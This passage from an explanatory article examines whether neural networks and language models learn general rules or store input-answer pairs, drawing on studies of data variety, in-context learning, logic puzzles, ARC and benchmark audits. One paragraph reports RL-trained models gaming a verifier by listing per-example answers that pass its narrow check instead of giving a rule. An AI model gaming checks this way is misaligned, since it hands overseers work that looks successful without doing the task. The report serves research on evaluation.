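None of the added commands contained the tested combinations. To find out whether the new verbs or the larger size caused the improvement, Zhou and colleagues cut the 20-fold set to the size of the 2-fold set while keeping its verbs. On Around Right, a model trained on this reduced set scored 96.1%, against 73.0% for the ordinary 2-fold set, so most of the gain came from variety. On GeoQuery, the same cut gave 43.6%, against 45.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Real questions are difficult in several ways, and adding new words addresses only one of them.

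Repetition alone lowered accuracy. When the researchers arranged training so that the same examples kept recurring, accuracy on GeoQuery's query split fell from 42.4% to 24.8%, and when the same words kept recurring, it fell to 1.7%. In the 20-fold set, repeating examples lowered accuracy by only 3 points. The researchers attribute the harm to recurring examples being easier to memorise.

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that variety has to be of the right kind. They used COGS, a synthetic dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in its training sentences, but as subjects in the test. Adding 60% more sentences with the same patterns but different words left accuracy at about 2%. Adding a new pattern, as in "a man painting the spaceship",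 raised accuracy from 0.0% to 32.0% when the new phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, though results varied widely between runs. When they appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%.

The position of the new phrases matters because, when old and new phrases both occur as objects, a network has evidence that one can stand in for the other. This is the shared context that the coverage principle requires. Without it, the extra pattern is just another isolated fact. This also explains why more data did help the GPT-2 models that learned random functions, whose data requirement grew faster than the square of the number of symbols. Each new example was likely to be a new combination, so more data also meant more variety.

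### From pairings to whole tasks

In the experiments so far, one rule holds for the whole dataset. Researchers have also trained transformers on data in which the rule changes from one sequence to the next. The network can then either store every rule in the training data and recognise which one applies, or learn to work out any rule from the sequence it is given. The second ability is called in-context learning, and it depends on the number of different tasks in training.

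Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared trained networks with ideal versions of both strategies. In their simplest task, the network is given balls drawn from an urn that holds eight types in unknown proportions, and predicts the next ball. A **memorising predictor** stores the contents of the training urns and bases its prediction on those that could have produced the draws. A **generalising predictor** assumes only that any mixture is possible. If 7 of the first 24 balls were red, it puts the chance of red at (7 + 1) / (24 + 8), or 25%. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns but can be badly wrong on a new one.

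The networks mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. With few urns they memorised. With more urns they generalised, and at intermediate numbers they generalised first and drifted into memorising as training went on. Two other tasks, linear regression and classification, showed the same pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues described the choice with a formula for the log odds in favour of memorising,

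log odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − C(D),

where N is the number of training steps and D the number of tasks. ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training sequences, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity, which grows as the list of tasks gets longer. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted only three constants (α, γ and one inside C), and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an R² of 0.97 on linear regression.

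The formula explains the drift towards memorising. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network uses the simpler, generalising predictor. Evidence for memorising then accumulates, but more and more slowly. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of C to ΔL would quadruple the time until the network switched. Adding tasks therefore delays the switch more than proportionally. Wider networks had a smaller penalty and memorised more, whereas extra width had slightly helped on the coloured shapes, so designers shouldn't expect network size to have a consistent effect.

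*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) shows most clearly where the switch falls. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence follows one of K transition matrices, which give the probability of each next symbol after the current one. The network can memorise the K matrices or estimate the current matrix from the sequence. In either case it can use the frequencies of single symbols or, better, of neighbouring pairs, which gives four regimes instead of two.

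Every network began by predicting from the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence. When trained on fewer than about 94 matrices, it then began to memorise them. When trained on more, it abruptly formed a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which also works for matrices that were not in its training data. Of 64 networks trained on 94 matrices and differing only in their random start, some formed the circuit early and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

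Gibson and colleagues found that the threshold depends on whether the network forms a general circuit before it memorises. The general circuit takes about the same time to form whatever K is, while memorising slows down as K grows. When they slowed the formation of the general circuit to test this, the threshold rose about twofold. Telling the network which matrix was in force, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. The threshold of 94 is therefore specific to one network and training procedure, and a designer can't apply it to another dataset.

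With between about 94 and 7,000 matrices, the networks generalised at first but later switched to memorising, after a delay that grew steeply as K approached 7,000. Above that number, the network seems unable to store the matrices at all. The estimate of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, but under their formula the delay can also become infinite once the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

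In simplified mathematical models, training on more tasks also improves performance on new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100, and more tasks were needed when inputs had more dimensions. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) held the number of training prompts at 1.2 million and spread them over 24 to 192 tasks. Using more tasks narrowed the performance gap between trained and new tasks, though for a kernel learner this was partly because accuracy on the trained tasks fell.

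### When more variety hurts

One recent result seems to point the other way. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, on synthetic worlds in which actions change the properties of various entities. Given the complete current state and one action, the model must write out the complete next state. The researchers trained it on worlds with 5 to 20 types of action and tested it on the same 200 questions each time, using only the five types that all versions shared. Accuracy fell from 98.7% with 5 types to 47.7% with 20, even though the rules for those five types stayed the same.

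A second experiment kept all 20 action types and the same number of training steps, but increased the number of distinct situations in which the model saw those actions from 50 to 1,600. Accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 20.8% to 46.3%. Adding situations therefore helped in the same study where adding action types hurt. A new action type adds a rule to learn, whereas a new situation adds a pairing under a rule already in the data.

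The lever machine makes the difference easy to count. Take a budget of 9,800 training examples.

| Dataset | Rules | Pairings per rule | Copies of each pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one setting per lever | 1 | 7 | 1,400 |
| One machine, five settings per lever | 1 | 35 | 280 |
| Twenty machines with unrelated rules, five settings per lever | 20 | 35 | 14 |

Going from the first row to the second reduces only repetition. Going from the second to the third leaves the evidence about each machine unchanged but cuts the training on it to a twentieth. This probably accounts for part of the drop that Long and colleagues measured, because their versions shared one training budget. Their comparison can't separate the effect of less training on each rule from interference between the rules. The decline was smaller but did not disappear in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters tested on the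 related task of identifying which actions are allowed.

Program code gave similar results. With 20 types of operation instead of 5, accuracy at predicting a program's next operation fell from 92.6% to 79.0%, though this result comes from a single run. Training on more distinct programs raised accuracy at predicting their final output from 19.2% to 28.6%. Varying the length of the action sequences also helped. A model trained only on sequences of 16 actions averaged 64.4% across test lengths from 1 to 16, while one trained on the same number of examples of mixed lengths averaged 99.0%.

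The transition matrices are also separate rules, yet adding more of them made networks generalise, because a single procedure, counting what followed each symbol, works for all of them and each sequence contains the evidence that the procedure needs. In the synthetic worlds, an action is a label with no description of its effect, and the question includes no demonstration, so the model has to store what each label does. Twenty lever machines could fit either case. If each machine adds its own constant to the lever and the setting, and every episode opens with a few pulls on the current machine, the extra machines give more practice in the same addition. If their rules are unrelated and the model sees only a machine's name, the model has to store a separate table for each one.

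## Do large language models learn the pairs or the rule?

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so any rule they ended with came from their training data. Large language models are first trained on enormous amounts of text (pretraining), after which they can already add, take remainders and follow simple logic. If a prompt states the rule of the lever machine, a modern model can work out the lamp without seeing any examples. A designer who then trains the model further on a small dataset (fine-tuning) doesn't need to teach it addition. The designer does need to check whether the model has connected the levers to the addition it already has or simply stored seven new links, since either would give a perfect training score.

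### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using a generator of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a few people. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Everyone makes a statement, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are of the same kind. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's statement would also be false, and knights never lie. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

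The generator can also change a puzzle slightly. A change to the logic replaces a statement or part of one, and the program ensures that the answer changes too. If Ann says instead that Bob is a knight, the only solution is that both are knights, so a model that has stored the old answer gets the new puzzle wrong. A change to the wording gives the people unusual names, reorders the statements or renames the roles. One wording change swaps the definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

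Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size from two people to eight. The training examples included a worked solution in some runs and only the final answer in others. Both models were small for their time and are now old. The puzzles were hard for most models in 2024. Of the 17 tested without fine-tuning, none solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

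### The LiMem score

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation with a score called LiMem, short for Local Inconsistency-based Memorization. It combines a model's accuracy on a set of puzzles with its consistency ratio, CR, which is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − CR).

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but only 36 of those 90 after one statement in each is changed, CR is 0.4 and LiMem is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This means the model solved 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

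The lever machine illustrates how to interpret the score. Its seven training pairings correspond to the original puzzles, and turning the dial to another setting corresponds to the small change. Turning the dial always changes the correct lamp.

| Learner | Accuracy on the training pairings | Still right after the dial turns | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Correct rule | 100% | 100% | 0 |
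| Correct rule, with random slips half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Even guessing | 14% | 14% | 0.12 |

A model that has memorised nothing can still score above zero, because it sometimes gets the original right and the changed version wrong by chance. If the two versions are equally hard, random errors can't push the score above 0.25. A model that solves nothing also scores near zero, so Xie and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

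### Memorising and learning at once

GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training puzzles with three and with five people. Memorisation scores on training puzzles were high, around 0.5 for eight-person puzzles, which is more than random slips would produce. They were higher on harder puzzles, higher for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini, and usually higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did. The exception was a wording change that swapped the definitions of knight and knave. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the model kept treating knights as truthful. If so, it learned that association in pretraining and not from the puzzles, and LiMem can't distinguish between these sources.

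Yet the same fine-tuning made the models better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on the answers alone to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so memorising 10,000 answers couldn't have produced this result. Llama3-8B, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles.

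The LiMem score rose during training even as the models became more consistent. The score is the share of training puzzles a model solves multiplied by the share of those it fails after a small change, so it can rise while the second share falls. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those after a small change. The score is 0.18, and the model solves only 2% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves 95% and fails 60% of those after a change. The score is now 0.57, but the model solves 38% of the puzzles in both forms. A high memorisation score therefore shows that a model has stored many answers, but not that it has learned nothing else. The Rules-and-Facts model showed the same for much simpler networks.

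Two further experiments tested what the models had learned from bare answers. In one, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the fine-tuned Llama3-8B. In the middle layers, it could separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, but it did much worse on the model before fine-tuning. In the other, every training answer was wrong, because the program had flipped the roles of a random number of people. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct, but on average the program flipped more than half of them, so the gain may come more from practice with the format. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve on five-person puzzles when all the answers were wrong, but it did when at most half of them were.

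Unlike in the faulty lever data, no single part of these puzzles reveals the answer. The only shortcut is to memorise whole puzzles, which becomes difficult when there are thousands of them. The next experiment used data in which one part does reveal the answer.

### Links that extend to new names

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. Each person had one of five facts, such as living in Paris, and each fact always went with the same second fact, such as speaking French. The models saw the first fact for everyone but the second for only a fifth of the people. The researchers then asked the models for the second fact about the rest. They call the ability to infer it "out-of-context reasoning" because nothing in the question links the two facts.

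The link was real in one version, as with Paris and French, and arbitrary in the other four. One of these reshuffled the cities and languages, so that Paris might go with Japanese. The others linked countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to kinds of music. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers, the five first facts and the five second facts, by the probability the model gave them. The table shows the average position of the expected answer, where 0 is the top.

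| Model | City and real language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

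Huang and colleagues conclude that one mechanism produces both useful generalisation and false beliefs. A model that learns that a new person lives in Paris infers that he speaks French and, by the same step, that he programs in Java. The results support this less evenly than the conclusion suggests. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give, and guessed at random among the five, would average 2. The result is better than that in 17 of the 20 cells with arbitrary links, but only slightly in a few. Pretraining may also explain much of the near-perfect performance on real languages, since a model can connect Paris with French without the new data.

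Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a much smaller model, a transformer with a single layer. Two matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, turn the person's name into an answer. When the two are separate, the trained model extends the link to new people. A model with a single combined matrix does not, although it can compute exactly the same functions. They trace the difference to gradient descent, which with separate matrices favours a solution in which the product of the two matrices has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. It is small when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix.

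A simplified calculation that leaves out the rest of the transformer shows why this fills in the missing fact. In a table with one row for each person and columns for Paris and French, where 1 means that the fact holds, Alice's row is (1, 1). Raul's row is (1, x) because the data don't include his language. The nuclear norm of these two rows is 2 if x = 1 and about 2.24 if x = 0, so a learner that keeps it small predicts that Raul speaks French. A learner that keeps the sum of the squared entries small, as gradient descent does with a single matrix, sets x to 0 and doesn't make this prediction.

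With a people like Alice and b people like Raul, the smallest nuclear norm comes at

x = √(a/b), or 1 if a is larger than b.

When a fifth of the people have both facts, a/b is 1/4 and x is 0.5. The link is only half as strong for new people, but French still scores higher than every other language, whose entries are 0. Only the ratio matters, not the number of people. Huang and colleagues likewise found that whether their one-layer model extends the link depends only on that ratio. Their calculation covers one layer and doesn't prove that models with billions of weights work the same way.

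This calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris causes anyone to speak French. When a dataset has one effect for each cause, a model gets the same evidence whether the link is a law or an accident of how the data was generated, and it extends the link to new cases either way. Suppose the lever data described many people pulling levers, always with the dial set to the lever's own number. A model could learn that everyone who pulls lever 3 lights lamp 6, and would apply this correctly to new people. A designer who tested the model only on new names could easily mistake this for a learned rule. The error would appear only in a test where lever 3 was pulled with the dial at a different number, such as 5.

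### Questions that flip the answer

If a model applies a stored link to similar questions so readily, the link should mislead it when a similar question has a different answer. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests this with questions about sets of three events. In one example, the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams to increase, but neither of those causes the other. One question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. A similarly worded question asks whether the monsoon will cause both to increase, and the answer is yes. One question of each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that stored one answer for each set of events would get every test question wrong.

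The generator also includes sets of events with a different causal structure, for which the same two questions have the opposite answers. Otherwise a model could learn that the answer to one form of question is always yes. A model that relied only on the form of the question would be right half the time.

Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on three types of causal structure, with 1,000 questions for each. In the first, one event causes the other two, in the second, the events form a chain, and in the third, two events cause the other one.

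| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually dropped from the training signal | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on answers alone to the model's reliance on similar wording. The table only partly supports this. If the model had stored answers by event, its accuracy would have fallen towards zero, but it stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The model seems to have learned very little from the answers, rather than learning the wrong link.

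A second experiment gives better evidence that wording misleads the model. The researchers inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples, without changing any of the causes. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on the full written reasoning, and by 9 points for the one trained with the reasoning steps gradually removed from the training signal. A rule about causes wouldn't depend on an irrelevant passage. However, the reasoning steps were close to templates, with a fixed sentence for each causal structure, so the large gains in the table may come partly from learning which sentence belongs to which kind of event.

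### One rule for each demonstration

A model can also build a table from the examples in its prompt, without further training. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what each one turns into, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models for their rule as well as their answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each about one idea such as "inside and outside". With the grids written out as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong, or that fitted the examples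 without capturing the intended idea. The same was true of about 7% of people's correct answers, although the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the human rules.

Some of these rules listed one case for each demonstration. In one puzzle, a grey template showed how to complete a coloured shape. o3 ignored the template and matched each finished shape to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration. This is like seeing three pulls of the lever machine and reporting three separate facts, each of them true. Such a list can still produce the right answer on a new grid by luck. Beger and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the same model often gave a different kind of rule when they repeated a puzzle. A written rule might also differ from the method the model used, but the rules matched the answer grids in more than 90% of cases.

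Training can encourage models to list pairs instead of finding a rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models examples of trains and asked for a rule that explains which way they go, such as that trains with red cars go east. Models trained by reinforcement learning, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, listed the direction of each train instead. The checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained this way, did not produce such lists. Helff and colleagues argue that the models didn't lack understanding but had found an easier way to satisfy the checker. A list of seven levers and their lamps would pass the same kind of check.

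### Results from late 2026

Newer models solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, so researchers have begun to test whether a correct answer comes from a rule that the model can use in other ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tasks for each of 400 puzzles. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

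Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct grid for 88% of the puzzles but passed all five tasks on only 38%. The same two figures were 73% and 21% for MiniMax M2.5, and 63% and 39% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 47% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 58%. Most of the models had little time to reason, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five independent tasks 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. To separate this from real inconsistency, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while five repeats of a single task did so in 20.2%, a real but modest difference. On 50 new puzzles written by the researchers, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. Some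 of the models had probably trained on the public puzzles, but the new ones were also harder, so the lower scores don't measure memorisation alone.

These failures mostly don't look like recall of memorised pairs. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21% of cases on the public puzzles. The model had written the right rule and then failed to follow it. A model that had only memorised the pairs would show the opposite pattern, giving correct answers without a general rule.

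Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency by writing a generator that produced 1,600 new puzzles like those in ConceptARC, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So for some puzzles the model had evidently found a rule that worked on all ten grids, and for many others it had something that worked only on some grids, such as a partial rule.

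The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations, which gives clearer evidence about the effect of more data. With three demonstrations of each puzzle, the network solved 18% of the test grids and all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, it solved 77% of the grids and all ten in 58% of the puzzles. This second result was better than any language model's, but the language models had only three demonstrations. Three demonstrations fit many rules, as the seven lever pairings do, and each further demonstration rules some of them out.

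### Reinforcement learning on generated problems

Despite this evidence of stored links, several studies have found that training on generated problems improves models on quite different problems. These studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

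*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* used questions that require several steps, such as finding the nephew of a friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. In one of its four datasets, the people are fictional, and the prompt contains articles about all 25 people in their world. The model cannot answer from memory, because the test worlds share no facts with the training worlds. After training on 10,000 such questions, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56% to 131% higher on real question-answering tests.

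The same study compared two ways of training models on generated arithmetic problems: reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. The researchers then tested the models on new arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions about real Wikipedia articles. The F1 score used for HotpotQA measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

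| Model | Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Arithmetic, accuracy | 2% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA, F1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Arithmetic, accuracy | 14% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA, F1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* interprets this as a sign that supervised training overfitted the models to the arithmetic task, while reinforcement learning taught them to combine facts. The smaller model did gain 0.04 on HotpotQA from supervised training, compared with 0.12 from reinforcement learning. Training on real questions still worked better than training on generated ones.

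Part of such gains can come from learning the answer format. When the researchers rewarded models only for putting their answers in the requested format, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43. The Qwen3 models, which already followed the format, gained little or nothing. Better formatting may also explain some of the gains that Stojanovski and colleagues found when they trained a larger Qwen2.5 model on their generated algorithmic problems. Its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry, without any practice in either subject. Results on established mathematics tests were mixed. After training on generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on the MATH benchmark, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points. Both gained half a point, less than the margin of error, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

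In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 problem generators that adjust their difficulty to the model. Once the model solved 90% of the problems at a generator's hardest level so far, the generator moved on to harder ones, for example by lengthening a list of numbers to sort. Training on more generators improved results on 50 others held back from training, which fits the finding that a wider range of tasks favours general methods over stored ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving, training on all 400 generators added an average of 3.4 points across six reasoning benchmarks. Continuing its original training added 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation.

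Most of this work used models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the gains may not be as large in the largest models. The results are consistent in direction, though, and don't contradict the findings about stored links. These generators produce new people, new numbers or longer lists each time, so a stored answer would seldom earn a reward. With the faulty lever generator, a model that always answered lamp 6 for lever 3 would get full marks throughout training, so reinforcement learning would strengthen the stored link as readily as the rule.

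## How can a designer tell that a dataset or a model relies on the pairs?

A model may not use a shortcut that its dataset contains, and it may memorise pairs even when no single part of the input reveals the answer. The designer therefore needs to audit the data before training and then test the trained model separately.

### Auditing the data

The audit has three steps.

1. Count the partners. For each lever, count how many dial settings appear with it, and for each setting, how many levers. If some partners are rare, use the effective number of partners, which is 2 raised to the entropy of the setting given the lever. A lever with two settings, one of which makes up 90% of its examples, has about 1.4 effective partners.
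2. Estimate the entropy of the answer given each part. Do this for the lever, for the dial, and for anything else a model can see, such as the wording or the length of the text.
3. Train partial-input baselines. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure: choose a part, delete the rest from the training and test examples, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set.

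The third step can find leaks that the designer never thought to count. The designer has to test the baseline on new examples of the training pairings, because a lever-only model scores 0% on held-out pairings, and a designer looking only for high scores could mistake that for a sign that the dataset has no leaks.

The table shows the audit for five versions of the lever data. The second part is the dial in every row except the last, where it is the other lever.

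| Dataset | Partners per lever | Entropy of answer given lever (bits) | Entropy given second part (bits) | Lever-only accuracy | Second-part-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Four settings per lever | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| All 49 pairings | 7 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 14% | 14% |
| Lamp is always twice the lever (mod 7), dial turns freely | 7 | 0 | 2.81 | 100% | 14% |
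| Which of two fixed partners is higher? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the lever and the dial each predict the lamp perfectly because they never vary separately, as the partner count shows. Lever-only accuracy is the same in the fourth row, but there the dial took every position without changing the lamp, so the lever does determine the lamp. In the last row, the entropies and baselines look normal because 50% is chance level for a question with two answers, and only the partner count shows the fixed pairs. Normalised mutual information summarises the partner count in one number, but a designer should keep the counts beside it.

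Small samples make the entropy look lower than it is. If every lever appears only once in a file, each has one lamp and the estimate is 0 bits, even if the generator is sound. With seven equally likely lamps, the true entropy is 2.81 bits. With ten examples per lever, the estimate is about half a bit too low on average. The designer can reduce this error by generating more examples. With 100 per lever, it is about 0.04 bits.

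### Three recent audits

*PetriBench*, released in September 2026, asks language models about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place whenever a "transition" fires. Its questions include whether a net can get stuck and how many different states it can reach in a given number of steps. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) checked whether surface statistics predicted the answers. They counted places, transitions, arrows and starting tokens, and for numerical answers they also used the numbers stated in the question. For each of the six tasks, they fitted a linear model to these statistics on four fifths of the questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split until every question had a score.

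Scores ranged from 4.83 percentage points below trivial guessing, on whether a net can get stuck, to 4.00 points above it, on whether a given transition can ever fire. Each yes-or-no task has 600 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about two points either way, and even the largest gain could be luck.

A linear model on totals can only find simple leaks. If a designer audited the faulty lever data by fitting a straight line to the lever numbers and rounding the result, the best line would get one or two of the seven lamps right, depending on how it rounds halves, even though the lever completely determines the lamp. A model with a separate on-off input for each lever would get all seven. Koussios and colleagues claim only that basic size and token counts don't reveal the answers, and their result supports that.

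A pretrained model's score on partial inputs reflects both what the model already knew and what it learned from the dataset. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two for benchmarks with pictures or video. They show a language model only the text of the questions and score it before and after training on the other questions in the same test set.

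| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (template questions about rooms on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (template questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The template benchmarks contain patterns that let a model guess answers without the pictures. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about depth, books are the closer object in 60 cases out of 64. The model learned almost nothing from MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from general knowledge. A designer who only prompted a model without the pictures would therefore have suspected MMMU instead of the template benchmarks.

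In *CausalSpatial* (2026), removing the image or the question text cut accuracy from 45–52% to 9–35%. The drop shows that the tested models needed both parts, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from more data made with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

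A third kind of audit deletes the information that should determine the answer. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ProverQA, a set of logic problems in which a language model writes the story and a theorem prover guarantees the logic. The solver must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The researchers deleted the universal rules, such as "all well-trained dogs are obedient", from 60 problems.

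| Model and prompt | Original problems | Universal rules deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 58% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 68% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, answer only | 65% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step by step | 65% | 53% |

Qi and colleagues conclude from the fall in accuracy that the models don't rely heavily on background knowledge. The remaining accuracy is harder to interpret. Guessing at random among three answers would solve 20 of the 60 problems on average, give or take about four. Guessing could therefore produce the lowest remaining score, 26, but would rarely produce the highest, 32.

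The models may have filled in the missing rules from common sense, since it is easy to guess that well-trained dogs are obedient. But the shortened problems kept their facts and their rules about named individuals, which may be enough to settle some of them, and the three answers may not have been equally common. If the researchers kept the original answer key, a careful solver who noticed the gap and answered "uncertain" would often have been marked wrong. Rerunning the prover on the shortened problems would help to separate these explanations, because a model that kept giving the old answer where the correct one had changed would be using something other than the stated rules. The equivalent test for the lever machine is to leave the dial out of the prompt and see whether the model still confidently names lamp 6 for lever 3, which would show that it has stored the link.

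### What a partial-input score can't show

A high score may be legitimate, as it is for the machine whose lamp is always twice the lever. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning models that saw only the options of multiple-choice questions sometimes picked the odd one out, such as the one item that didn't belong in a kitchen, but sometimes recalled facts or eliminated options sensibly. The audit in *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore also has the models guess the missing question. It flags an item only if they choose the right option but their guessed question doesn't match the real one.

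A low score doesn't rule out whole-pair lookup. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence, choosing from A, C and E for the first and B, D and F for the second. Each of the nine combinations stood for one label, and every code word occurred once with each label, forming a Latin square with three rows like the full lever table. In the most extreme version, the nine combinations were the entire dataset. A model can then score 100% by storing the combinations if it sees both code words, but it can do no better than chance if it sees only one.

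Real data can hide a milder version of this problem. A model that saw only the second sentence of the original SNLI pairs scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard.

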